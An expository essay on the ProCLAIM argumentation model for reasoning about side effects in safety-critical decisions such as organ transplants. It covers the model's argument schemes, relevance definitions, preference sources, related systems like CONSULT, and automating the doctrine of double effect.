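The fullest account of the inference is from Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions*. They write the prediction of a side effect as

```
R ∧ C ∧ intended(A) ∧ Γ  |~  side_effect(S)
```

As before, `Γ` is the background theory, `A` is the set of proposed actions and `S` is the side effect. The facts are now split into `C`, which the participants already take for granted, and `R`, which somebody is introducing, so that everyone can see what the new facts contribute. The actions appear inside `intended` because the participants deliberate before acting.

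A further inference leads from `side_effect(S)` to an undesirable goal `g`. For example, an agent infers from the donor's HIV that the patient will have HIV after the transplant, and from this that the patient will have a severe infection. The second inference must also be able to use facts about the patient. Otherwise a doctor could not argue that the infection does no further harm to someone who already has it.

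ProCLAIM adapts the scheme by Atkinson and colleagues in which an action leads to new circumstances that realise a goal and promote a value. In *Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model*, Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues (2007) drop the value because they assume that all participants want to promote the same one, the patient's quality of life. They also presume that a proposed action is appropriate once some minimum conditions hold, such as an available lung and a possible recipient. An opponent therefore has to argue that the action will realise some undesirable goal `g`, and a side effect that leads to no such goal does not count against the action.

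Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues leave both `|~` and `Γ` unspecified, so different participants may use different ones. One agent can use default logic and another rational closure, while a doctor relies on clinical judgement. They only need to share a vocabulary and a form of argument. The model is for doctors and software agents from different hospitals, whose medical criteria often conflict. Imposing a single background theory would settle in advance many of the disagreements they are there to discuss. The 2005 proposal also required the mediator's own knowledge base to tolerate inconsistency, so that it could accept opposite conclusions about the same lung.

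Because of this flexibility, what counts as relevant depends on the agent. A donor's smoking history changes nothing for an agent whose theory has no rule about smoking. The flexibility also means that ProCLAIM by itself guarantees none of the postulates for defeasible inference. For instance, whether a participant keeps a warning after learning something it expected depends on the consequence relation it uses.

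### Global and local contexts

The global context contains the facts and actions that participants have put forward during the deliberation. The local context of an argument contains only those introduced in its own line of argument. Suppose one doctor objects to transplanting a lung because the donor smoked, and another because the donor had HIV. The local context of a reply to the second objection includes the HIV but not the smoking.

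Local contexts keep arguments short and make it clear which objection a reply addresses. With a monotonic consequence relation they would also be safe, because anything that followed from part of the facts would follow from all of them. With a defeasible relation, a side effect may follow in a local context but not in the global one, or vice versa.

For example, a doctor might propose penicillin in one line of argument while another line already includes the fact that the patient is allergic to it. The local context of the proposal does not include the allergy, so the treatment looks harmless there until somebody combines the two lines. Local contexts are suited to building arguments, but an agent that has to predict what will happen to the patient should reason from everything in the global context.

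### Relevant facts and relevant actions

In the 2007 version, a participant could introduce new facts if they were consistent with the context and none of them already followed from it. This stopped participants from repeating or contradicting what everyone had accepted, but it still allowed irrelevant facts, such as the donor's taste in music.

Definition 5.1 of the 2012 paper ties relevance to the side effect. A set of facts `R` is relevant when

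```
C ∧ intended(A) ∧ Γ      does not |~  side_effect(S)
R ∧ C ∧ intended(A) ∧ Γ  |~           side_effect(S)
```

Conversely, a fact removes a side effect if the side effect follows without the fact but not with it. Under Definition 5.2, an action is likewise relevant when including it among the intended actions changes whether the side effect follows.

In the hepatitis C case, the context at first contains only an available lung and a possible recipient, and the intended action is the transplant. It does not follow from these that the recipient will be infected. Once somebody adds that the donor has hepatitis C, it does follow, so the donor's infection is relevant and becomes part of the context.

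Next, somebody adds that the patient already has hepatitis C. If `S` is "the patient carries virus from this donor", `S` may still follow, and the new fact matters only for the inference from `S` to `g`. If `S` is "an uninfected patient becomes infected", `S` no longer follows, and the new fact is relevant under Definition 5.1. The informal description of the case left the choice of `S` open, but the agent must write `S` down before it can apply the definition's test.

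Early antiviral treatment is a relevant action under Definition 5.2 because the infection no longer follows when the treatment is added. Treatment that starts only after doctors detect the virus is not a relevant action, because it affects only whether the infection is severe.

Under a monotonic relation, adding a fact can make a side effect follow but can never stop it from following. A patient's existing infection could not remove an earlier prediction, so nobody could introduce it as a relevant reply. ProCLAIM therefore needs a defeasible relation for its defences, even if some of its objections could work with a monotonic one.

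The reversed test has a problem, however, because it checks only whether the side effect stops following, and an agent can lose a conclusion without gaining any reason to believe the opposite. In the earlier wastewater example, an agent using rational closure predicted that a discharge would warm the river, then dropped the prediction when it learned that the discharge was toxic. Under the reversed test, the toxicity counts as a relevant fact that removes the side effect, so someone could cite it to answer the objection that the discharge would warm the river.

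The obvious repair is to require more for a defence than for withdrawing a prediction. An agent may stop predicting warming when `S` no longer follows, but it should need `¬S` to follow before it can argue that the river will stay cool. This still permits the good defences in the transplant case, because the rule about infected patients gives a positive reason to expect no new infection.

### A missing fact and a false one

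Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues write that a fact `R` is relevant when the outcome differs "if R does not hold", but their formula only removes `R` from the premises. These are different comparisons whenever the agent makes presumptions about `R`.

Let `R` be the fact that the patient already has hepatitis C, and let `S` be a new infection. If `R` is true, `S` does not follow. If `R` is missing, whether `S` follows depends on what the agent presumes.

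| What the agent presumes about the patient | Does S follow with R left out? | Does S follow with R false? | Is R relevant by the formula? | Is R relevant by the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing either way | no | yes | no | yes |
| Already infected | no | yes | no | yes |

Accounts of the example usually assume that the agent presumes the patient is uninfected, so nobody notices the difference between leaving infection out of the premises and denying it. More generally, if an agent presumes `R` false and its consequence relation satisfies cut and cautious monotony, it reaches the same conclusions whether the premises omit `R` or deny it.

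The last row is plausible. Hospitals used to reserve organs from donors with hepatitis C for patients who had the virus, and an agent that learned its defaults there might presume that any patient offered a lung from such a donor is infected. It would then give no warning. The formula would also classify the patient's infection as irrelevant, since adding it changes nothing. Yet the agent concludes that the transplant is safe only because it presumes the infection, and a negative blood test would overturn that conclusion.

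The formula suits a mediator that has to decide whether a submitted fact adds anything to the discussion. The wording is better for deciding what to find out, because it also identifies the unstated presumptions on which a verdict depends. An agent in a hospital needs to make both kinds of decision, so it should probably run both comparisons.

### The six argument schemes

An argument in the 2007 paper is a tuple with five places: the context, the newly introduced facts, the proposed actions, their effect, and the undesirable goal that the effect realises. An argument in favour of the action has `nil` in the last place, meaning that the effect realises no undesirable goal. Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues define six schemes by restricting what can go in each place.

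In the table, `m` stands for the minimum context, `p` for the original proposal, `r` for facts, `s` for effects, `g` for undesirable goals and `a` for an added action.

| Scheme | Purpose | Context | New facts | Actions | Effect | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS1 | Propose the action | m | none | p | none | nil |
| AS2 | Object to it because of some fact | m | r1 | p | s1 | g1 |
| AS3 | Reply that the effect will not occur | m ∪ r1 | r2 | p | none | nil |
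| AS4 | Reply that the effect is not undesirable | m ∪ r1 | r2 | p | s1 | nil |
| AS5 | Reply that a further action prevents the effect | m ∪ r1 | none | p ∪ a | none | nil |
| AS6 | Object that a reply leads to a new harm | context of the reply, with its facts | none | as in the reply | s2 | g2 |

Each scheme has critical questions that lead to the next schemes. AS1 prompts the question of whether there is any contraindication, the medical term for a reason not to give a treatment. A participant who has one states it with AS2. The mediator can then offer the other side three questions: whether the effect will occur in the circumstances, whether it will realise the undesirable goal in those circumstances, and whether some action would prevent it. These lead to AS3, AS4 and AS5. Each of those replies prompts the question of whether the reply itself introduces something harmful.

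The context grows as the participants argue. A fact that an objector puts forward as `r1` joins the context before anyone replies, and any fact in the reply is then added to it. Proposed actions accumulate in the same way. Each scheme represents one point at which the added information changes a conclusion.

An AS2 argument introduces a harm by adding a new fact, whereas an AS6 argument bases the harm on what has already been stated. AS6 also requires at least one effect that the earlier objection did not include, so that an opponent can't answer a reply by repeating the objection.

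AS5 is defined inconsistently. The formal definition keeps the original effect `s1` in the tuple, with `nil` as the goal. The diagram and the worked example leave the effect empty, which fits the critical question about preventing it, and the table above follows them. Read literally, the formal definition describes an action that lets the effect happen but makes it harmless, as when doctors wait for hepatitis C to appear and then cure it. Facts have separate schemes for the two cases, AS3 and AS4, and actions seem to need two as well.

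### Smoking, HIV and endocarditis

Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues work through three lines of argument about the same proposal, to transplant a donor's lung into a patient.

The first objection is that the donor smoked. The donor's doctors use AS2 to argue that the patient may therefore reject the lung, which would mean graft failure. The patient's doctors use AS3 to reply that this will not happen because the donor had no COPD. The reply denies only that smoking leads to rejection in this case, and the fact that the donor smoked stays in the context throughout. In the 2005 paper, the donor had smoked 40 pack-years, or a pack a day for 40 years, and general guidelines suggested discarding lungs from donors above 20 to 30 pack-years. But some physicians accepted any smoking history if the donor had no COPD and a chest X-ray showed no scarring of the lungs.

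In the second line, the donor had HIV. The objection is that the patient will also have HIV, a severe infection. The patient's doctors use AS4 to reply that the patient already has HIV. They do not deny the effect, so `s1` stays in the tuple, but it no longer realises the undesirable goal.

The donor's doctors then use AS6 to argue that if both people have HIV, the transplant could cause a superinfection, which would be severe. They need no new fact for this argument, because the context already includes the donor's HIV, and the reply has just added the patient's to defeat the earlier prediction of harm.

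The third donor had endocarditis, an infection of the lining of the heart, caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus viridans*. The objection is that the patient will catch the infection. The reply, an AS5 argument, is to give the patient penicillin. The donor's side answers that the patient is allergic to penicillin and will suffer anaphylaxis, a violent reaction. Because the allergy is new information, this is an AS2 argument. It is directed at the combined plan of transplant and penicillin, since the allergy would have been irrelevant to the transplant alone.

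The published table records anaphylaxis as realising the goal "severe infection", presumably by mistake, since anaphylaxis isn't an infection. An agent would need the correct entry, because with only the goals listed in these examples it could derive the allergic reaction without recognising it as undesirable.

The allergy argument defeats the claim that the whole plan leads to no undesirable goal. It doesn't establish that the endocarditis will harm the patient, since the penicillin may still work against the bacteria. The doctors can therefore look for a different antibiotic, an option that an agent would lose if it recorded only "penicillin rejected, transplant unsafe".

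### How a warning falls

The replies in these dialogues remove warnings in different ways, which affects what the hospital has to monitor afterwards. After an AS3 reply, the hospital expects the effect not to occur, but after an AS4 reply the effect still occurs and can have further consequences, as in the superinfection argument. If the hospital recorded both replies only as "objection answered", it would not know that it still had to monitor the patient with HIV.

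AS5 removes the warning only as long as someone intends to carry out the added action. If the hospital runs out of penicillin and drops it from the plan, the prediction of infection returns, even though no fact about the donor or the patient has changed. The agent has to link its verdict to the treatment, so that cancelling the treatment reopens the verdict.

A reply can also replace a general fact with a more specific one. The example in 2007 was a donor with cancer. Cancer in general is a reason to reject an organ, because the recipient might develop it, but a cancer that is not systemic might not be a reason to. Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues sketched a seventh scheme for such replies and a move that lets a participant challenge others to be more specific. The 2012 paper uses skin cancer as its example.

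Replacing "the donor has cancer" with "the donor has skin cancer" amounts to adding the specific fact, because skin cancer implies cancer. If the background theory treats this implication as strict, the premises "cancer and skin cancer" are equivalent to "skin cancer" alone, and the agent must draw the same conclusions from both. The withdrawal is therefore defeasible, whereas any logic could explain a withdrawal that came from removing a premise. Taking the general term out of the context is still useful, since it keeps later participants from arguing about cancer in general when everybody knows which cancer it is.

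An agent can also withdraw a prediction because a premise turns out to be false, and this does not require a defeasible relation. But if the donor never smoked, the agent has to recheck every argument whose local context contained the smoking history, including those that favoured the transplant.

One of the reasons from 2005 outweighs the harm without defeating the prediction of it. Doctors may accept a lung from a donor with hepatitis C for a patient who would otherwise soon die, but they still expect the infection and still think it is bad. In ProCLAIM's terms, both inferences hold and `g` remains. An agent that represented the patient's desperate state as an AS4 reply would wrongly record that the infection is harmless, and might then conclude that it needs no treatment.

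### Evidence and hypothetical arguments

Participants in the 2007 game could not dispute a fact. Once somebody had said that the donor smoked, the others could argue only about what followed from that. Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues listed arguments about beliefs as future work, and in the 2012 model participants can also argue about the evidence for a fact.

If an agent's premises include the evidence for a claim, new information can defeat a conclusion instead of forcing the agent to retract a premise. When the laboratory mixes up two samples, an agent with the premise "the donor has hepatitis C" has to delete it. If the premise is "the laboratory reported hepatitis C", the agent can keep it, since it is still true, and add that the samples were mixed up. This undercuts the inference from the report to the infection. The agent loses the same prediction in both cases, but in the second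 it only adds information.

The second representation is better for an agent that may have to change its mind again. If the laboratory later finds that it did not mix up the samples, the original report is still among the premises and the warning comes back. An agent that had deleted the infection would have to learn of it again. But representing evidence requires more rules about how reliable each test is and what can go wrong with it.

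The 2012 model also allows hypothetical arguments, which assume a fact when there is no evidence for or against it. For example, a hospital might offer a pancreas before the donor's hepatitis C test is back. A participant can then argue that if the donor has the virus, the transplant will infect the patient. This argument shows that the missing test result matters, but the agent should not conclude from it that the patient will be infected.

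Under Definition 5.1, a fact is worth checking if the agent would draw different conclusions depending on whether it is true or false. If the patient already has hepatitis C, the conclusions may be the same either way, and the hospital can go ahead without waiting for a test. Waiting for a test that couldn't change the decision would only give the organ more time to deteriorate.

When several facts are unknown, an agent can miss a harm by checking them one at a time. Suppose it presumes that the donor has no endocarditis and the patient has no penicillin allergy, then varies each fact separately. With endocarditis alone, the doctors add penicillin and the plan is safe. With the allergy alone, they don't need penicillin and the plan is again safe. The agent finds the harm only when it supposes both at once. Ten unknown facts give 1,024 combinations, so in practice somebody has to choose which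 ones to consider.

### Can an expected fact remove a warning?

ProCLAIM doesn't require the postulates for defeasible inference, but one can ask what its defeaters would look like if a participant's relation satisfied them. Write `c` for the context, the intended actions and the background theory together, and suppose that `r` removes a warning:

```
c      |~           S
c ∧ r  does not |~  S
```

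By cautious monotony, an agent that concludes both `S` and `r` from `c` must still conclude `S` after adding `r` to `c`. So if adding `r` defeats `S`, the agent did not already expect `r`. For example, learning that a patient has hepatitis C can defeat the prediction of a new infection only if the agent did not already expect the patient to have hepatitis C.

Cautious monotony seems right for predictions. If the agent had expected the patient to be infected, it should have taken this into account from the start. It also gives a reason for the 2007 rule that new facts must not already follow from the context. If "follow" means defeasible consequence, the rule excludes exactly the facts the agent expected, and under cautious monotony those facts could not have removed a warning.

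Predicting actions is more troublesome. Suppose a hospital gives antivirals to nearly every patient who receives an infected lung, and the agent has learned to expect this. It then predicts no lasting infection and gives no warning. But if doctors prescribe the drugs because of the warning, then without a warning they lose their reason to give the treatment the agent was relying on. The agent can avoid this problem by taking only proposed actions as premises and having no rules for inferring anyone's intentions. This restriction is easy to state in ProCLAIM because it represents intended actions separately.

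Rational monotony has a stronger consequence. It says that an agent keeps a conclusion unless it learns something that it had presumed false. Applied to the warning above, this gives

```
c  |~  ¬r
```

so an agent that satisfies the postulate must have presumed in advance that every possible defeater was false.

In the HIV case this is plausible, because most patients do not have HIV and an agent can reasonably presume that this one doesn't. The same goes for the patient's allergy, which defeats a prediction of safety. In the smoking case, however, an agent that warns about the smoker's lung and drops the warning on learning that the donor has no COPD must have presumed that the donor *did* have it. Many heavy smokers never develop the disease, and the doctors who object to the lung need not believe that this donor has it, because they object on the grounds that he might. Tolchinsky, Atkinson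 and colleagues write that the smoking history "may lead to a graft failure", though the tuple lists rejection as the effect without the "may".

Such a warning is far from a prediction that the lung will fail. Suppose that of 100 donors with this smoking history, 30 have COPD and 70 don't, and that the lung fails in 24 of the 30 cases with COPD and one of the 70 without. The risk is 25% before any examination and about 1.4% after one that rules out COPD. A hospital that objects to any risk above 10% will object at first, then accept the lung after a clear result.

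But the clear result should have been expected, since it had a 70% chance. Cautious monotony forbids withdrawing a warning because an expected fact is confirmed, yet doctors routinely order a test, expect it to be clear, and lift a precaution when it is. If `|~` means "the risk is above 10%", the agent also "concludes" both that the donor has COPD and that he doesn't, since the chances are 30% and 70%. It would be a mistake to combine such conclusions as if they described a single expected outcome.

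The result about presumed defeaters need not apply to an agent that satisfies system P but not rational monotony. Such an agent could have no opinion about COPD, warn about the lung, and withdraw the warning after the examination. In a preferential model, though, this requires the agent to rank some state where the donor has COPD and the lung fails as more normal than one where he doesn't have COPD and the lung works. The ordering then measures the agent's caution rather than what normally happens, so the agent shouldn't use it to predict anything else.

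It seems better to keep predictions of side effects separate from precautions. The postulates are reasonable standards for predictions. A precaution is a decision about what to do while the facts are uncertain, and it depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For the smoker's lung, the agent could decline to predict rejection and still recommend against transplanting the lung before examining it for COPD. ProCLAIM could represent the reason for the examination as a hypothetical argument, but with only the six schemes, the donor's doctors would have to claim more than they believe.

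The same question arises for AS1, the opening argument that the action is safe. If the agent infers from the minimum context that the transplant will realise no undesirable goal, then by rational monotony it must presume that every fact that could defeat this conclusion is false. For lungs, the fixed criteria that surgeons once relied on listed such facts, including a history of smoking. Surgeons now use lungs from many donors who do not meet those criteria, so an agent that treated every unmet criterion as a contraindication would often begin the deliberation with a false presumption.

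AS1 could instead mean only that nobody has yet derived a side effect. The agent then presumes nothing about the donor, and an objection adds a conclusion without removing any. This reading is safer because the agent doesn't treat a lack of information as evidence of safety. However, it doesn't specify how much the agent must know before the hospital may act on an unopposed proposal.

The minimum context is a natural place to settle this in ProCLAIM. A hospital could require a donor's HIV result there, so that nobody can propose the transplant without it, and leave participants to raise the patient's penicillin allergy if penicillin comes up. Each required result delays the proposal, and when the organ is deteriorating, the delay itself puts the patient at risk.

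## How ProCLAIM settled conflicts, and what it left out

When a ProCLAIM deliberation ends, the mediator usually holds relevant arguments on both sides. For example, one doctor has argued that a lung will harm the patient, and another has replied that it won't. The mediator settles as many of these conflicts as it can by preferring one argument to the other, then works out the grounded extension from the arguments and attacks that remain. An argument is justified if it belongs to that extension, and defeated if a justified argument successfully attacks it. An argument that is neither justified nor defeated is called defensible, meaning the mediator could not settle the matter.

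### Five arguments under different preferences

A proposal with two problems and a solution to each makes a tree of five arguments. In the 2005 lung example, the two problems would be that the donor smoked and had hepatitis C.

- P: transplant the lung.
- H1: the donor smoked, so the graft will fail.
- R1: it won't fail for that reason, because the donor had no COPD.
- H2: the donor had hepatitis C, so the patient will have a severe infection.
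- R2: the infection does no further harm, because the patient already has hepatitis C.

H1 and H2 both attack P. P does not attack them back, because it rests on a presumption. In the lecture slides *Argumentation in AI*, Tolchinsky (2007) writes that presumption into the opening scheme as the premise that no contraindications are known. H1 and R1 contradict each other, so each attacks the other unless the mediator prefers one of them. The same is true of H2 and R2.

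| Preferred on smoking | Preferred on hepatitis C | Justified | Defeated | Defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | none | none | all five |
| R1 | R2 | P, R1, R2 | H1, H2 | none |
| R1 | neither | R1 | H1 | P, H2, R2 |
| R1 | H2 | R1, H2 | P, H1, R2 | none |
| H1 | neither | H1 | P, R1 | H2, R2 |

Each dispute has three possible outcomes, which gives nine combinations. The transplant is justified in only one, defensible in three and defeated in five. A credulous agent could recommend the transplant even before anyone had settled either dispute, because with no preferences there are four preferred extensions, and one of them contains P.

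The result also depends on letting an objection attack its reply. If only the reply could attack, R1 and R2 would have no attackers, and the transplant would be justified because they came last, whatever their merits.

A defensible proposal leaves the hospital without an answer. If a treatment can wait, it is sensible to look for more evidence. But a donated lung deteriorates within hours, so waiting soon amounts to discarding it, and the doctors have to decide on grounds that the mediator did not have.

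### Where the preferences come from

The mediator bases its preferences between arguments on guidelines, past cases and the standing of the people who endorse each argument. In Tolchinsky's lecture, standing means a transplant doctor's reputation or the official role of someone who deals with wastewater.

These sources can disagree. The general guidelines of the time favoured H1 for a heavy smoker, while a respected specialist who had examined the lungs might endorse R1. Always following the guidelines would defeat much of the purpose, since according to the lecture, an action in safety-critical work may be appropriate even if it violates them. Always following the specialist doesn't seem right either, because someone who has examined the donor is a good authority on whether he had COPD, but not necessarily on how often smokers' lungs fail in general. So the weight of an endorsement should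 probably depend on the claim being endorsed.

Guidelines also mix precautions with predictions. A limit on a donor's smoking history partly reflects how much risk the guideline's writers were willing to accept, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular lung will fail.

The third source is a store of past cases. Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues (2006) compare cases by the arguments people submitted in them. If doctors argued about smoking and COPD in two cases, the earlier case is relevant to the later one, even though the donors may differ in age and blood group. The mediator uses similar cases to assign strengths to conflicting arguments. It can also submit an argument that proved relevant before but that nobody has raised this time.

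The designers also meant the store to correct the guidelines. They would be revised to allow a kind of transplant that broke them but repeatedly went well, and to forbid a kind that complied with them but went badly. But a discarded lung has no outcome, so although the store's records can be used to show that doctors were wrong to accept a lung, they can show that doctors were wrong to reject one only if somebody successfully argued for transplanting a similar lung. Ten successes in a row are also weak grounds for changing a guideline, because a kind of lung that fails 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance of producing them.

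### What the applications tested

The transplant application grew out of CARREL, an agent system for allocating organs and tissues under the rules of the Catalan and Spanish transplant organisations. CARREL+ added the deliberation between doctors. Tolchinsky, Cortés and Grecu describe CARREL+ in a chapter of *Agent Technology and e-Health* (Annicchiarico, Cortés and Urdiales, 2008). The system was a demonstrator for ASPIC, a project in which seven universities and research laboratories worked with two companies to build general argumentation software.

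ASPIC supplied an engine that constructs and evaluates arguments, and a component that tracks whose move it is and which moves are legal. CARREL+ used its stored argument schemes to restrict the legal moves further, and it evaluated conflicts in a separate component that could consult sources such as the agents' reputations. ASPIC's model of inference satisfies a set of minimal rationality postulates, but this does not establish that the verdicts of CARREL+'s separate evaluator satisfy them.

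Someone also had to write the schemes, and an early version for transplants had ten, linked by critical questions. Tolchinsky's lecture treats building this collection as a problem in its own right. It proposes generating the schemes by filling in the general ones from lists, first with an action, then with the relevant kinds of fact, and then with an undesirable goal and the effect that leads to it. The published list of undesirable goals includes severe infection, graft failure, cancer and intoxication. This saves work, but a doctor who foresees a harm that isn't on the list has no scheme for raising it as an objection.

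In the wastewater application, agents deliberate about whether a factory's discharge is environmentally safe, given a treatment plant and the river beyond it. Environmental regulations replace the criteria for organs, and the rest of the architecture stays the same. This is some evidence that the design is general, though it provides little evidence about whether the verdicts are right.

Neither application seems to have got beyond demonstration. The published material consists of worked examples like the smoker's lung, in which the designers chose the arguments and knew which ones ought to win. Transplant teams do not appear to have tried the system on a set of real donors, so there is no figure for how often its verdicts agreed with theirs or how many organs it would have saved. Tolchinsky, Cortés and Grecu call CARREL+ one of ASPIC's two major validation environments, but the result they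 emphasise is that the argumentation components could be integrated with agent software. Deliberation may well reduce the number of discarded organs, as was hoped, but this appears to be untested.

### How H2 lost its force

Doctors have since tested one of ProCLAIM's standard objections. In 2005, H2 was a strong reason not to give the lung to a patient who did not have hepatitis C. In *Heart and Lung Transplants from HCV-Infected Donors to Uninfected Recipients*, Woolley and colleagues (2019) reported a trial in which surgeons transplanted organs from infected donors into 44 uninfected patients, 36 of whom received lungs and 8 hearts. The patients began a four-week course of two antiviral drugs, sofosbuvir and velpatasvir, within hours of the operation.

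The virus was detectable in 42 of the 44 recipients shortly after the transplant, so the prediction that infected organs transmit it was correct. But the first 35 patients to complete six months of follow-up were all alive, with working grafts and no detectable virus. With so few patients, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%. Lung recipients in the trial needed treatment for acute rejection more often than a comparison group, although the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Hospitals now also transplant such organs outside trials, as Peghin and Grossi describe.

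For an uninfected patient, R2 is unavailable, and the antivirals provide a new reply to H2:

```
R2*: give antivirals, and the infection will not be severe
```

The tree has the same shape as before. A mediator that relies on guidelines from 2005 prefers H2 to R2*, so the transplant is defeated. With the same donor and patient, a mediator that knows of the trial prefers R2*, and if R1 also wins, the transplant is justified.

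A doctor can put forward R2* while the old rule about infected organs stays in place, but whether the reply has any effect depends on the preferences, which can also be out of date. The case store could make this worse, because its older cases would include uninfected patients harmed by an infected organ, but none in which doctors had tried the new drugs, which did not yet exist. The more such cases it held, the more strongly it would support H2. An agent that learns from cases therefore needs to record which treatments were available at the time, and to give less weight to an old failure that a new treatment would have prevented.

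### Unopposed proposals

By 2012, Tolchinsky and colleagues had dropped the assumption that facts are undisputed. Other assumptions are harder to relax, such as the presumption that a proposed action is safe until someone finds a contraindication.

ProCLAIM's safeguard is the mediator, which guides the participants through the possible objections, so the lack of an objection is some evidence that none applies. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the participants notice problems. Suppose that 4% of donors have a dangerous condition. If the doctors notice it three times out of four, a donor nobody objected to has about a 1% risk of having it. If they notice it only one time in four, the risk is about 3%, so the deliberation has hardly reduced it. ProCLAIM gives the same verdict in both cases. A designer could improve it by having it record, for each serious contraindication,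 whether somebody checked for it and with what test.

### Harms that have to be compared

In ProCLAIM, everyone also shares the same list of undesirable goals, and any one of them is enough to reject the action. Tolchinsky's definition of the task supports this, because the agents deliberate about side effects that would *justify* not going ahead. On this reading, trivial harms never get onto the list. In transplantation, the doctors on both sides plausibly want to avoid the same outcomes for the patient. Shared goals are less plausible for wastewater, where a discharge may harm people downstream and forbidding it may harm the factory. Regulations can settle which harms count, but this means adopting the regulator's priorities.

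Even where everyone agrees on the list, whether a harm justifies refusal can depend on the alternative. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying while waiting for another lung, and the lung on offer carries a 5% chance of a fatal infection, with all other risks equal. If the mediator accepts the argument from infection, the transplant is defeated and the patient faces the larger risk. ProCLAIM could reasonably assess only whether the action is safe and leave the decision to the doctors, but the thesis also describes the mediator's output as an assessment of whether the action should be undertaken. For the patients who most need a transplant, an unsafe one can still be better than waiting.

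One repair would be to treat "leave the patient on the waiting list" as a proposal too, and let the doctors object to it. Both proposals might then be defeated, and the hospital would know that it had to choose between two harms. To choose, it would need to know how likely and how bad each harm is.

Nothing in the six schemes supplies either quantity. ASPIC's engine does attach numbers to arguments, but they don't fill the gap. It gives each fact and rule a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and offers two ways of calculating the strength of an argument. Under the weakest-link method, an argument is as strong as its weakest part. Under the last-link method, it is as strong as the last defeasible rule in it. Take a warning about hepatitis C with these parts:

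| Part of the warning | Degree of belief |
|---|---|
| The donor has hepatitis C | 0.5 |
| An infected organ infects the patient | 0.95 |
| The infection will be severe | 0.8 |

The warning has a strength of 0.5 by the weakest link and 0.8 by the last link. If the reply has a strength of 0.7, the warning loses under the first method and wins under the second. Neither figure is the probability of the harm, which would be 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 38%, if the three numbers were probabilities, each conditional on the previous step. None of the three numbers depends on whether a severe infection means a week in bed or death. A mediator that used either method would be comparing how well supported the arguments are, but the hospital also needs to know how serious the harm would be.

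### Two safe solutions that are unsafe together

The tree of five arguments also misses harm caused by interactions between the treatments that different replies propose. Suppose the first objection is that the donor had hepatitis C, and the reply is to give sofosbuvir. The second objection is that the donor carried tuberculosis, and the reply is to give rifampicin, an antibiotic. The mediator may well prefer each reply to the objection it answers, and then the transplant is justified. But rifampicin sharply lowers the amount of sofosbuvir in the blood, so a patient who takes both drugs may not be cured of hepatitis C.

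Neither line of argument mentions the other's drug, so the interaction does not appear in either local context. A participant who knows about it could describe both drugs in a single objection, because ProCLAIM's arguments may contain several actions. But the evaluation does not check for interactions between branches. It would help if the mediator, after finding a proposal justified, combined every treatment that the successful replies rely on into one plan and opened that plan to objections before announcing a verdict. The same step is needed when side effects are tolerable individually but not together.

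### Later systems for choosing drugs

Medical researchers have applied parts of this approach to more ordinary decisions. *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions* (Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, 2018) describes CONSULT, a system for people recovering from a stroke who need to control their blood pressure. CONSULT builds an argument for each treatment that a British clinical guideline allows. It attacks the argument if the treatment has failed this patient before, if it has caused the patient side effects, or if an equivalent treatment is cheaper. Like ProCLAIM, CONSULT uses the grounded extension, and Kökciyan and colleagues cite the 2012 ProCLAIM paper on the importance of safety when they explain this choice.

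In CONSULT, preferences are themselves arguments. In one example, a doctor says that tests show an earlier mini-stroke, and the patient, Eric, denies having had one. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. A third argument, that the doctor's claim is stronger, then attacks Eric's attack on that claim, and the doctor's claim becomes justified. This helps with predictions of harm because someone who thinks a guideline is out of date can attack the preference based on it.

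CONSULT's rules also cover a harm that depends on a combination of drugs. The guideline advises patients who take a beta-blocker and need a second drug to add a calcium-channel blocker rather than a diuretic, because this lowers the risk of diabetes. Kökciyan and colleagues encode this advice as a preference for the calcium-channel blocker. This is less strict than ProCLAIM's treatment of harm, since the diuretic remains available if the patient can't take the preferred drug. However, the rule exists because the guideline's writers already knew about this pair, and Kökciyan and colleagues leave the general case of patients with several illnesses and many drugs for future work.

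The rules for single drugs let side effects exclude treatments too easily, because they use plain implications from a symptom to not offering a drug. Dizziness excludes all six kinds of drug except the calcium-channel blocker, which headaches exclude. A patient with both symptoms therefore cannot be offered any drug, even if something else caused the symptoms. For a patient under 55, dizziness alone produces a contradiction, because another rule says to offer one of two drugs, both of which dizziness excludes. Kökciyan and colleagues presumably meant the rules to apply only to symptoms that a drug had caused, as their critical question about side effects does, but the formulas leave out the cause.

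*Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by several of the same researchers, addresses this omission. It includes a scheme for reasoning from an effect to its cause, so that someone can ask whether the drug caused the symptom. It also distinguishes contraindications, which are known from the patient's details and rule the treatment out, from side effects, which appear after the patient has tried the treatment and may be tolerable. An agent that uses these schemes can therefore recognise a harm without automatically rejecting the treatment, which ProCLAIM's schemes do not allow.

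The evidence for these systems is still limited. The 2018 paper works through a single clinical example. Sassoon and colleagues developed their schemes by interviewing a general practitioner and checked them on a small set of high blood pressure cases. When they published, they were still preparing new cases to compare the system's conclusions with those of a panel of doctors.

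## Side effects in machine ethics and automated planning, 2017 to 2026

ProCLAIM rejects any action that leads to an undesirable goal, so it can't accept a harm for the sake of a larger benefit. The doctrine of double effect, a principle of moral philosophy, sometimes permits this. Roughly, an agent may knowingly cause harm if it doesn't intend the harm or use it to produce the benefit, and the benefit is much larger. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into a test that a program can run. The paper belongs to machine ethics, the study of how computer systems can take ethical considerations into account.

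### Means and side effects

The program starts from a set of background axioms, Γ, and a description of the situation, σ. A utility function gives each fluent a number at each moment, which is negative if the fluent is bad. An action passes the test if it meets four conditions:

1. The program can't prove that the action is forbidden.
2. The total utility of the action's effects, up to a chosen time, is above a threshold.
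3. The agent intends at least one good effect, and the program can't prove that it intends a bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every premise that mentions an object involved in the bad effect, then runs the inference again. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. Otherwise, the bad effect was only a side effect.

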